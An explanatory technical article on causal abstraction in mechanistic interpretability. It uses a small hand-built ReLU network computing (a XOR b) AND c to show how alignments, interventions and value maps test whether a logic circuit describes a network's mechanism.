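# Neural networks as logic circuits: causal abstraction and how claims about mechanism are tested

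## What does it mean to call a small network a logic circuit?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. It holds when changing a part of the system has the effects that the simpler description predicts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use this relation to give claims about a network's inner workings an exact meaning. For example, calling a small network a logic circuit means claiming that particular parts of it act as particular logic gates and that the network produces its answers through them.

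### Units, weights and gates

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by repeated arithmetic. Between input and output it computes intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and the value of a hidden unit on a given input is its activation. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training normally finds the weights and biases, though a person can pick them by hand for a small enough problem.

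A logic gate takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. AND returns 1 when both its inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is. NOT has a single input and flips it. A logic circuit is a set of gates in which the outputs of some are inputs to others. A circuit's truth table lists the final output for every combination of inputs, so a circuit with k inputs has a table of 2^k rows.

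ReLU units can reproduce some gates exactly when their inputs are 0 or 1. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formulas, ReLU(1 − x) for NOT x and ReLU(x + z − 1) for x AND z. In the AND unit, x + z − 1 equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and ReLU returns 0.

XOR is harder because no single ReLU unit computes it. Suppose one did, with weights u and v and bias k. It must return 1 on (1,0) and (0,1), so u + k = 1 and v + k = 1. It must return 0 on (0,0), so k is at most 0. On (1,1) it then returns u + v + k = 2 − k, which is at least 2, but XOR requires 0. A network therefore needs more than one unit to compute XOR, which is why studies of mechanism use it so often.

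### The example network

Take a network with three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, three hidden units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(a − b)
- h2 = ReLU(b − a)
- h3 = ReLU(c)
- y = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 1), which counts as 1 when it is above 0.5

With only eight possible inputs, the whole computation fits in a table.

| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h2 + h3 − 1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
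| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit h1 is 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, and h2 is 1 only when a is 0 and b is 1. They are never 1 together, so their sum equals a XOR b. Unit h3 copies c. The output unit follows the AND recipe, with h1 + h2 as one input and h3 as the other. The network therefore computes (a XOR b) AND c, and y is 1 only on the inputs (0,1,1) and (1,0,1).

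On these eight inputs y is always exactly 0 or 1, so applying the threshold of 0.5 doesn't change the result. The threshold matters when someone forces the hidden units into a combination that no input produces. For instance, setting all three to 1 gives y = 2, which still counts as 1.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a ReLU network of thirteen variables whose first layer contains the same two differences as h1 and h2. The network uses this pair to check whether two inputs are equal, which is XNOR, the negation of XOR. When the inputs are equal, both units are 0.

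### Behaviour and mechanism

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's behaviour as only its function from inputs to outputs, so the columns for a, b, c and y describe that behaviour completely. Claiming a mechanism also means assigning gates to hidden units and saying that the output depends on those units as the circuit's wiring specifies.

The gap between the two claims is easy to see, because a different circuit has the same truth table.

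- The XOR-first circuit computes X = a XOR b, then returns X AND c.
- The AND-first circuit computes P = a AND c and Q = b AND c, then returns P XOR Q.

When c is 0, X AND c is 0, and so are P and Q, so both circuits return 0. When c is 1, P equals a and Q equals b, so both circuits return a XOR b. The circuits therefore agree on all eight rows, but they use different intermediate values. On the input (1,1,1), the XOR-first circuit returns 0 because X is 0, while the AND-first circuit returns 0 because P and Q are both 1 and their XOR is 0.

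The AND-first circuit can also be built as a network. The first layer would have two units, ReLU(a + c − 1) and ReLU(b + c − 1), and the second would take their difference in both directions and add the results. This network would behave exactly like the example network. Which circuit a given network implements is therefore a fact about its internals that testing on inputs and outputs cannot establish.

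The number of competing formulas grows quickly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted 56 formulas for two-input XOR that use only AND, OR and negation and nest no more than three levels deep. They also split the question of how a network implements XOR into which combination of gates it uses (the algorithm) and where in the network those gates sit, neither of which a truth table can show.

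Some well-known explanation methods are designed to describe only a network's behaviour. LIME, for example, explains a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs on a set of similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME's makers consider it a benefit that two models with the same behaviour but different internal structure get the same explanation. This is a problem for anyone asking about mechanism, because the explanation can't show which internal structure a model has.

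Trained networks can compute Boolean functions correctly even when most of their hidden units are not logic gates by themselves. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks on the complete truth tables of randomly generated formulas. Depending on network size, 98.7% to 99.9% of the networks' tables were correct in every row. The researchers then counted the distinct values each hidden unit took across all inputs, because a unit that takes three or more values cannot be a gate by itself. Only about 10% of units in the first hidden layer, and about 20% on average across layers, took at most two values.

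They read this as a reason to doubt that such networks reason in circuits at all, but the low percentages show only that most single units are not gates. Groups of units may still act as gates. For example, XOR also equals ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). The first unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it fails the check, yet the two units together compute XOR without error.

In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) learn a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from data and then translate it into a ReLU network, so the mechanism is known from the start. Even so, they claim a logical meaning only for certain units or small subnetworks (subsets of the units and connections), not for every unit separately. They also warn that ordinary training afterwards may not preserve the match between circuit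 and network.

The same caution applies to language. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether networks learn that negation reverses an inference, so "dance" implies "move" but "not move" implies "not dance". Further training on negated examples raised the accuracy of a version of the language model BERT from 2.2% to 90.0% on negated examples whose words had not appeared under negation in that training. The researchers still called this weak evidence that BERT had learned the rule, because solving a task has no formal link to any particular internal structure.

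### The network as a causal model

Looking at the hidden units can rule out some circuits. In the table above, the inputs (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) produce the same hidden activations (0, 0 and 1), but a AND c is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. This means a AND c can't be computed from h1, h2 and h3 alone, so the AND-first circuit fails as an account of these units.

Reading activations can rule out a circuit in this way, but it cannot establish one. A fourth hidden unit, h4 = ReLU(a + c − 1), connected to the output with weight 0, would compute a AND c perfectly without affecting the output. A probe, a small model that researchers train to extract information from a network's activations, would find a AND c in h4 every time. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this objection to probes in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Testing whether a unit affects the output requires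 changing the unit's activation.

Causal models are a natural way to describe such changes. A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing each variable from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's usual rule with a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged.

The example network fits this definition. Its seven variables are a, b, c, h1, h2, h3 and y. Its rules are the formulas for the hidden units and the output, and feeding in an input sets a, b and c. The XOR-first circuit is also a causal model, with the variables a, b, c, X and an output.

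On the input (0,0,1), y is normally 0. If we set h1 to 1 and leave a and b at 0, the network's output becomes ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1. The matching intervention in the XOR-first circuit sets X to 1, which gives 1 AND 1 = 1. On the input (0,0,0), the same interventions give ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 0 in the network and 1 AND 0 = 0 in the circuit. The two therefore agree even in situations that never arise when the network runs undisturbed. Causal abstraction requires such agreement across a family of interventions. The usual test, an activation swap, sets the value to one the network computed on another input.

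With the extra unit h4 in place, the same procedure exposes it at once: y stays the same whatever value h4 takes.

In a neural network, a researcher can read every variable exactly and set any of them to any value, as often as needed. Most sciences cannot experiment like this. A neuroscientist records from a small fraction of a brain's cells and disturbs them crudely, and an economist can seldom intervene at all. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", without the usual problem of unobserved causes.

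In a sense, the low-level causal facts are known in advance, since the weights determine everything the network does. The example network's weights are also easy to interpret, which is rare after training. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. They report that inspecting its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the obvious step-by-step algorithm. We still need a simpler description of such a network and a way to tell whether that description is true.

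### Why researchers study networks this small

A small network can be checked completely. The example network has eight inputs, so there are 64 ways to pair one input with another for a swap. Its three hidden units have seven non-empty subsets, and there are five ways to divide them into groups. A person could check every case in an afternoon, and a computer could do it almost instantly.

These numbers grow quickly. If the task is to compare pairs among four objects, each with one of three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs. Testing one intermediate variable with values taken from a second input requires 6,561 runs, and testing both intermediate variables together, each with its own source input, requires 531,441. A network with 30 hidden units has more than a billion subsets of units. For larger tasks and networks, researchers must sample interventions and use heuristics to search for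 groupings, so if they find no rival explanation, it may only be because the search missed it.

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could list every subnetwork. The one in their main XOR example has two hidden layers of three units each. They concede that such toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects a problem found in small networks to disappear in large ones should show why. That seems right for defects in the tests themselves. If a criterion accepts a wrong circuit when every case can be checked, there is little reason to trust it when most cases can't be.

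### Where the approach came from

The theory of causal abstraction is older than its use on neural networks. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models of the same system, at different levels of detail, predict the same effects of interventions. Their cautionary example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. These act on heart disease in opposite directions, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, tightened the definitions and introduced constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable stands for a separate group of low-level variables.

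The 2020 study of negation in BERT intervened on the model's internal states to test whether they acted as a variable in a simple algorithm. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues combined this kind of experiment with the formal theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats constructive abstraction as the theory's central notion and as especially useful for AI models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, uses causal abstraction to define when a high-level description of a network's component is correct.

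## How can several hidden units act as one logic gate?

Some gates need only one unit. The simplest example is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs, a and b, that each have weight 1, the sum a + b can only be 0, 1 or 2, and the threshold determines which gate the unit computes.

### Gates made from one unit

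| Gate | Total | Threshold | Unit outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | a + b | 1.5 | the total is 2 |
| a OR b | a + b | 0.5 | the total is 1 or 2 |
| NOT a | 1.5 − a | 1 | a is 0 |

*NEXUS* (Tang, 2026) uses these same settings for spiking neurons, which send either a pulse or nothing, and builds adders, multipliers and whole language models from the resulting gates. The AND and OR thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring totals, so small errors in the total rarely change the output. The gates stayed more than 98% accurate under random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2.

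With a negative weight, one unit can combine NOT with another gate. A unit whose weighted sum is a − b and whose threshold is 0.5 outputs 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, so it computes a AND NOT b.

A single threshold unit can't compute XOR either, whatever its weights and threshold. Suppose a unit has weights u and v and outputs 1 when its total is at least t. Humphrys lists what XOR would require:

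- On (1,0) the unit outputs 1, so u ≥ t.
- On (0,1) it outputs 1, so v ≥ t.
- On (0,0) it outputs 0, so 0 < t.
- On (1,1) it outputs 0, so u + v < t.

Adding the first two conditions gives u + v ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is greater than t, so u + v is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. The proof needs all four conditions. With both weights at −4 and t at −5, for example, only the condition for (0,0) fails, and the unit computes NAND, the negation of AND.

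On a graph, the four possible input pairs are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit separates them with a straight line. XOR is 1 at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. A ReLU unit with a cutoff of 0.5 has the same limit, because ReLU(z) is above 0.5 exactly when z is.

Tang writes XOR as (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b) and uses five units: two for NOT, two for AND and one for OR. An online demonstration, *xor network*, replaces the NOT units with negative weights, so it needs only two hidden units and an output unit.

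In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) list the sizes of small ReLU networks that compute each kind of logic gate. Their AND, OR and NOT networks have one layer with one unit per bit, while their XOR network has two layers and is two units wide per bit. They prove that replacing every gate in a circuit with the corresponding network gives a larger network that computes the same function and has roughly the same wiring as the circuit.

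Anyone who builds a network this way knows from the start which units make up each gate, but researchers studying a trained network have to propose a group of units and show that it acts as a gate.

### The pair that carries XOR

In the example network, h1 and h2 compute the two halves of Tang's formula. NOT b is 1 − b, so putting a and NOT b into the ReLU recipe for AND gives ReLU(a + (1 − b) − 1), which simplifies to ReLU(a − b), or h1. So h1 computes a AND NOT b, and by the same argument h2 computes NOT a AND b.

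The network has no separate unit for the OR. The output unit adds h1 and h2, which gives the same result as OR because they are never both 1. Their sum is |a − b|. When the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals (a − b)², which *The XOR Problem* gives as one algebraic form of XOR.

The two hidden units together determine a XOR b, but neither does alone. When h1 is 0, for instance, a XOR b could be 0 (if the inputs are equal) or 1 (if a is 0 and b is 1). The following map takes the pair's values to X, the variable that stands for a XOR b in the XOR-first circuit.

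| h1 | h2 | Inputs (a, b) that produce this pair | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0,0) and (1,1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1,0) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0,1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | undefined |

The last row has to stay undefined. If we force h1 and h2 to 1 while c is 0, the network gives y = ReLU(1 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1. The circuit returns X AND 0, which is 0 whether X is 0 or 1, so no value of X matches the network's output in that state. Geiger and colleagues allow such gaps in the map, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a value for every combination of activations.

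Geiger and colleagues also give a procedure for filling in the map, which is to run the network and the circuit on every input and pair the group's activations with the value of the circuit's variable on that input. If the same activations are paired with two different values, the group can't stand for that variable.

The example network is small enough to try this on all seven non-empty groups of hidden units, and five fail. For example, the group {h1, h3} has activations (0,0) on both of the inputs (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), but X is 0 on one input and 1 on the other.

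That leaves {h1, h2} and the full set {h1, h2, h3}. The full set passes this check, but it includes h3, which the output unit uses as its copy of c. If we set the three units to (1,0,1) while the input c is 0, the network outputs 1. In the circuit, X is now 1 but c is still 0, so the output is 0. Only {h1, h2} works as the XOR gate.

### Three steps from network to circuit

An alignment assigns each variable of a logic circuit a separate group of units and a map from that group's activations to the variable's values. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping units, merging units and merging values.

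1. **Drop h3.** The output unit now takes c directly, and its rule becomes y = ReLU(h1 + h2 + c − 1). The technical name for this step is marginalization.
2. **Merge h1 and h2 into one variable.** Its value is the pair (ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a)), and the output depends on the sum of the two numbers. Nothing has been lost yet, because the new variable still holds both activations.
3. **Merge the values.** The pair (0,0) becomes 0, and both (1,0) and (0,1) become 1. The merged variable is now X = a XOR b, and the output rule becomes ReLU(X + c − 1), which is X AND c.

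When we drop h3 from the description, we keep its effect by connecting its input straight to the unit it feeds. If we instead deleted h3 from the network, y would be ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), which is 0 on every input.

Only the third step loses information about the pair. Once (1,0) and (0,1) have the same value, the circuit no longer records which of the two inputs was 1. This is safe here because the output unit gives h1 and h2 the same weight. If h2 had a weight of 0.4, the input (0,1,1) would give y = 0.4, which counts as 0, while (1,0,1) would still give 1. Treating (1,0) and (0,1) as one value would then be wrong, even though the pair's activations would be the same.

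Geiger and colleagues compare this step to an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck is misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. A good description includes only the distinctions that affect the outcome, and the example network's output doesn't depend on which of a and b is 1.

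Merging values can go wrong even when the resulting model gives the right answer on every input. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. The network outputs half the sum of three units, ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2). The first two add up to the difference between the numbers, so for 1 and 2 the output is (0 + 1 + 3)/2 = 2.

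They drop the third unit, merge the other two, and reduce the pair to a single bit that records whether x1 is the larger number. (The paper sets the bit to 1 when the first unit is at least 0, but that is always true of a ReLU unit, so the condition has to be "above 0".) The final model returns x1 when the bit is 1 and x2 when it is 0.

This simplified model always outputs the larger number, but it can fail to match the network when we intervene on the pair. If we keep the inputs at 1 and 2 but set the pair to (3,0), its activations on the inputs 4 and 1, the network outputs (3 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3. In the simplified model, the bit becomes 1, so the output is x1, which is 1. The outputs differ because the network's output unit uses the size of the difference, while the bit records only its direction.

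The example network contains the same kind of pair, with one unit for each direction of a difference. That pair can be reduced to one bit because the inputs are 0 or 1, so any nonzero difference has size 1. What a group of units represents therefore depends on both the inputs it receives and the units that use its output.

### Four units for one equality test

Larger groups work in the same way. An example is hierarchical equality, which is what Geiger and colleagues call the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. With letters for objects, AABB and ABCD are True, while ABCC and BBCD are False. The obvious circuit tests each pair for equality and then tests whether the two results are equal.

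*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the simplest version, a thirteen-variable network whose objects are bits. Geiger and colleagues give each pair of bits two hidden units like h1 and h2. D1 is the sum of the first pair's units, and D2 is the sum of the second pair's. Each sum is 0 when the bits in its pair match and 1 when they differ.

A second hidden layer computes ReLU(D1 − D2), ReLU(D2 − D1), D1 and D2. The first two of these add up to |D1 − D2|. The output unit then applies ReLU to

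|D1 − D2| − 0.99·D1 − 0.99·D2

and the answer is True when the result is 0.

- If both pairs match, every term is 0, so the answer is True.
- If one pair matches, the total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is False.
- If both pairs differ, the total is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is True.

The minus signs are essential. With weights of +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98, and the answer would be False.

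The full version in *Causal Abstraction* uses shapes instead of bits. Each shape is a list of two numbers. The square is (−0.812, 0.456), the triangle is (0.682, 0.333) and the pentagon is (0.012, −0.301). Each pair of shapes takes four units to compare, because the network compares both numbers in both directions.

For a square followed by a triangle, the differences are −0.812 − 0.682 = −1.494 and 0.456 − 0.333 = 0.123. Two units compute the first shape minus the second and take the values 0 and 0.123. The other two compute the second minus the first and take the values 1.494 and 0. For two identical shapes, all four units are 0.

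The four units together therefore represent whether the pair is equal. The value map sends (0, 0, 0, 0) to True. The six ordered pairs of different shapes produce six other patterns, which the map sends to False. The map is undefined for all other combinations of activations, as it is for (1, 1) in the example network.

D1 and D2 are now the sums of four units each, so they measure how far apart the two shapes in a pair are. The first of the network's two outputs is

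|D1 − D2| − (1 − ε)·D1 − (1 − ε)·D2

where ε is a very small positive number. Since |D1 − D2| equals D1 + D2 minus twice the smaller of the two, the formula simplifies to

ε·(D1 + D2) − 2·min(D1, D2).

In the simpler form, the output is 0 if both pairs match. If exactly one pair matches, the minimum is 0 and only the small positive term remains, so the output is positive. If both pairs differ, the subtraction makes the output negative, as long as ε is small enough.

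A positive first output therefore means False. *Causal Abstraction* labels this output "True", but in the accompanying tutorial notebook it is class 0, which is False, and the network solves the task only if the output is read that way. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger sets ε to 10⁻⁶ and adds a second output that is always 10⁻¹⁴. The larger output determines the answer. When both pairs match, the first output is 0, so the small constant makes the answer True instead of leaving a tie.

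With the notebook's ε and the paper's shapes, the three cases come out like this:

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | First output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square, square | triangle, triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| square, triangle | pentagon, pentagon | 1.617 | 0 | 0.0000016 | False |
| square, triangle | pentagon, triangle | 1.617 | 1.304 | −2.608 | True |

In the last row, both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so |D1 − D2| is 0.313, and a network that used only this value would incorrectly return False. Subtracting almost all of D1 and D2 corrects this. Subtracting all of them (ε = 0) would make the output 0 whether one pair matches or both do.

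The sizes of D1 and D2 reach the second hidden layer, as the size of the difference did in the network for the larger number. Here they don't invalidate the merge, because the answer depends only on whether the first output is above the tiny constant. The merge would fail only for two different objects so close together that min(D1, D2) is less than about half of ε·(D1 + D2). The notebook rounds its random objects to two decimal places, which rules this out because any two different numbers are then at least 0.01 apart.

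The three operations also turn this network into the circuit. Geiger and colleagues drop the second hidden layer, merge each set of four units, and merge each set's activations into two values, True and False. The handcrafted network made no mistakes on 100,000 generated examples and matched the circuit in all 2,048 activation swaps that Geiger ran.

The grouping is easy to find here because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights to produce it. When they trained a network on the same task, they found the circuit's variables only after rotating the activations into new coordinates.

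### Reading logic from single units

Researchers can also start from recorded activations, without proposing a circuit first. In an early attempt, *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, Hu and Tian (2022) reduce each hidden unit's activation to "active" or "not active" and look for pairs in which one state almost always implies another. Each implication becomes an arrow in a graph that also includes the network's predictions.

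One graph describes an image network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. When unit 28 is active, unit 31 is nearly always active too, and when the network predicts "even", unit 26 is nearly always inactive. Implications like these, found in the training data, also held well on test data for networks that process images, text and program code.

Hu and Tian found the implications only in trained networks, where they appeared even when the inputs were random. This suggests that they come from the learned weights and not just from patterns in the data.

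For the example network, a graph of this kind would contain two implications and their contrapositives:

- If h1 is active, h2 is not.
- If y is 1, h3 is active.

The implication between h1 and h2 matches the undefined row in their table. But the graph has no arrow for the XOR gate, because the gate relates three units and each arrow links only two. When y is 1, either h1 or h2 is active, but not always the same one.

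An arrow also doesn't have to be a causal link. An active h1 implies an inactive h2 only because both depend on a and b. If we force h1 to 1, h2 doesn't change.

Hu and Tian also intervened on the network. To make it predict the digit 2, they looked for units whose activity implies that prediction, followed the arrows to the units that these imply in turn, and activated those. The prediction changed as intended, and they conclude that the graph is a causal abstraction of the network. Since the method activates a set of units together, a changed prediction is good evidence that the set influences the output, but weaker evidence for any single arrow.

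*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) describes NeuroLogic, a later method that also starts from activations. It turns activation patterns into logical rules over "hidden predicates", which are true-or-false statements about the network's internal state.

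## When does a logic circuit count as a causal abstraction of a network?

To count as a causal abstraction of a network, a circuit must predict the effects of interventions on that network. We can make this requirement exact by specifying which network interventions correspond to which circuit interventions, and what it means for their effects to agree. The definition below is Geiger and colleagues' definition for neural networks.

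### Translating states and interventions

An alignment gives each circuit variable its own group of units and a value map. It covers the whole network, including the inputs and the output, so any units that the circuit ignores go into a leftover group.

For the XOR-first circuit, the alignment looks like this. Capital letters stand for the circuit's variables, and O is its output.

| Circuit variable | Group of units | Map |
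|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {a}, {b}, {c} | each value stays the same |
| X | {h1, h2} | (0,0) becomes 0; (1,0) and (0,1) become 1; anything else is undefined |
| O | {y} | 1 if y is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| (leftover) | {h3} | none |

These small maps together determine two larger ones. The first, τ (tau), translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the circuit. It applies each variable's map to its own group of units and ignores the leftover units. For example, on the input (0,1,1), the hidden units are 0, 1 and 1, and y is 1. The map τ turns this state into A = 0, B = 1, C = 1, X = 1 and O = 1.

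The second map, ω (omega), translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. Setting the pair (h1, h2) to either (1,0) or (0,1) becomes setting X to 1. Setting an input unit becomes setting the matching circuit input.

Changes to h3 have no translation because h3 belongs to the leftover group. A change to h1 alone has none either. Suppose we set h1 to 0 and leave h2 as it is. When a = 1 and b = 0, the pair (h1, h2) changes from (1,0) to (0,0), so X changes from 1 to 0. When a = 0 and b = 1, the pair stays at (0,1), so X stays at 1. Setting X to a fixed value would make it the same on both inputs, so ω covers only interventions on whole groups.

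### Two routes to the same state

The circuit is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if the following equation holds for every intervention i that ω can translate:

τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

- L is the low-level model, here the network.
- H is the high-level model, here the circuit.
- Solve(L, i) is the complete state of the network while i is in force, with every other unit following its usual rule.
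- Solve(H, ω(i)) is the complete state of the circuit under the translated intervention.

On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the circuit. Both procedures must produce the same state.

Suppose the input is (0,0,1) and we set the pair to (0,1). In the network, y = ReLU(0 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and τ gives A = 0, B = 0, C = 1, X = 1 and O = 1. In the circuit, we set the inputs to 0, 0 and 1 and set X to 1. The output is 1 AND 1 = 1, so the two states agree.

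Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs. For each of the eight inputs, the circuit must give the right output, and its intermediate variable must match the value held in the hidden units.

The input and output maps need to be fixed in advance. If we could choose the output map freely, we could read y above 0.5 as 0 and everything else as 1, and the same network would count as computing (a XOR b) NAND c. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adds this restriction to the older definition. Its input map leaves the input unchanged and its output map picks the network's highest-scoring answer, so an algorithm can be an abstraction only if it gives the same answers as the network.

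### Checking the XOR-first circuit

For each of the eight inputs, we can leave the pair unchanged or set it to (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1). That makes 32 comparisons, all of which we can settle with two observations.

1. When we leave the pair alone, the map turns its activations into a XOR b, which is the circuit's rule for X.
2. Whenever the map is defined, h1 + h2 equals X. Since h3 equals c, the output is y = ReLU(X + c − 1), which is X AND c. This is the circuit's rule for O, and it holds whether the pair came from the input or from an intervention.

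The remaining interventions set y directly, and the network and the circuit agree under these because nothing in either comes after the output. The equation therefore holds in every case, so the XOR-first circuit is an abstraction of the example network.

### Why the AND-first circuit fails

The AND-first circuit, with P = a AND c and Q = b AND c, has the same truth table, but it is not an abstraction of the example network with P and Q in the hidden layer. Suppose it were.

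1. P and Q would each have a group of units from h1, h2 and h3, and the two groups would share no unit.
2. Hold a at 1 and b at 0, and switch c from 0 to 1. P changes from 0 to 1, so at least one activation in P's group must change.
3. The units h1 and h2 depend only on a and b, so they stay the same. Only h3 changes, so h3 must be in P's group.
4. Now hold a at 0 and b at 1, and switch c again. Q changes from 0 to 1, so by the same reasoning h3 must be in Q's group.
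5. The groups then share h3, which contradicts the first step.

If a map is undefined for activations that are awkward to translate, the equation fails when those activations occur in an ordinary run, because Geiger and colleagues send any state without a translation to a special marker that never equals a real state of the circuit.

The earlier argument against this circuit was that the hidden activations don't determine a AND c. The new proof doesn't rely on that, so it also applies to a network whose three hidden units copy a, b and c and whose later layers compute the same final answer. In that network, the copies of a and c together determine P, and the copies of b and c together determine Q. The proof still applies because both groups need the copy of c.

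Overlap is banned because a circuit lets us change one variable without changing the others. On the input (0,1,0), P and Q are both 0. If we set P to 1 in the circuit, Q stays 0 and the output becomes 1. In the network of copies, we can't change P alone, because setting P to 1 means setting the copies of a and c to 1. All three copies are then 1, so Q also becomes 1 and the network outputs 0.

Using separate groups of units for P and Q is not enough either. The extra unit h4 from earlier, which has weight 0, equals P on every input, and a similar unit could equal Q. But on the input (0,0,0), setting h4 to 1 leaves the network's output at 0, while the circuit predicts 1 XOR 0 = 1, so the equation fails.

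The result depends on the network. In the network built earlier from the AND-first circuit, P and Q each have their own unit, and the XOR-first circuit fails instead. When c is 0, all the hidden units are 0, so their values don't depend on whether a and b differ.

### What undefined values concede

The map for X has no value for the pair (1,1), since neither 0 nor 1 would fit. The XOR-first circuit therefore counts as an abstraction of the example network only if the map is allowed to have gaps. Under the stricter rule of Beckers and Halpern, which allows none, it would not count.

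There is a good case for allowing the gap. No input produces (1,1), so the network's response to that pattern plays no part in how it computes its answers. Geiger and colleagues leave every such pattern undefined.

The definition still covers some states that no input produces. For example, no input with a = b = 0 produces the pair (1,0), but the equation must hold when we set the pair to (1,0) on such an input. The circuit has to predict what happens when group values from different inputs are combined, but it makes no prediction about group values that no input produces.

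For the example network, we can work out how far the map could stretch. Only the sum h1 + h2 matters to the output:

- If the sum is at most 0.5, the output counts as 0 whatever c is, so the pair acts like X = 0.
- If the sum is above 0.5 and at most 1.5, the output counts as 1 exactly when c is 1, so the pair acts like X = 1.
- If the sum is above 1.5, the output counts as 1 even when c is 0, and no value of X fits.

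The network therefore still computes an AND after a small disturbance to the pair, but doubling the pair's activations to (2,0) stops it from doing so. Similarly, if two units in a group always have equal activations, the definition doesn't cover what happens when someone sets them to different values. Using a circuit to predict the effects of unusual activations requires evidence beyond the abstraction itself.

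### Weaker and stronger definitions

The equation goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues, who called the relation an exact transformation. Their version has no groups. It uses a map between states, a list of interventions for each model, and a map between the two lists. This last map must satisfy two conditions:

- Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that someone could actually carry it out.
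- The map must preserve order. If one intervention extends another by setting further variables, their translations must be related in the same way.

In their example, a person can darken a room by removing one light bulb and then a second. Removing both bulbs is an extension of the intervention that removes only the first, and a simpler model of the room has to preserve this relation between the two interventions.

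Rubenstein and colleagues compare probability distributions instead of single states, because their models include random influences. Beckers and Halpern object that this test is too permissive, since some distributions can hide a real causal difference. For example, suppose a and b are fair coin flips and we may intervene only on a. Whatever value we give a, a XOR b equals 1 with probability 1/2. A high-level model that represents a and a XOR b as two independent fair coins, A and X, therefore predicts every distribution correctly and counts as an exact transformation. But in the network, changing a while b stays fixed always changes a XOR b.

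Their first repair is to require agreement for every distribution over the inputs. If b is 1 with probability 0.9, then a XOR b is 1 with probability 0.9 when a is set to 0, but only 0.1 when a is set to 1. Two unrelated coins can't reproduce that difference. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which a high-level model still passes after losing the causal link between two of its variables. It adds that the test gets weaker as fewer interventions are allowed.

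Beckers and Halpern's second complaint is that researchers could hide a mismatch by choosing the map between interventions, ω, separately from the map between states, τ. In their own definition, τ-abstraction, τ determines ω. A low-level intervention translates to "set X to 1" only if τ maps the low-level states compatible with it to exactly the high-level states in which X is 1.

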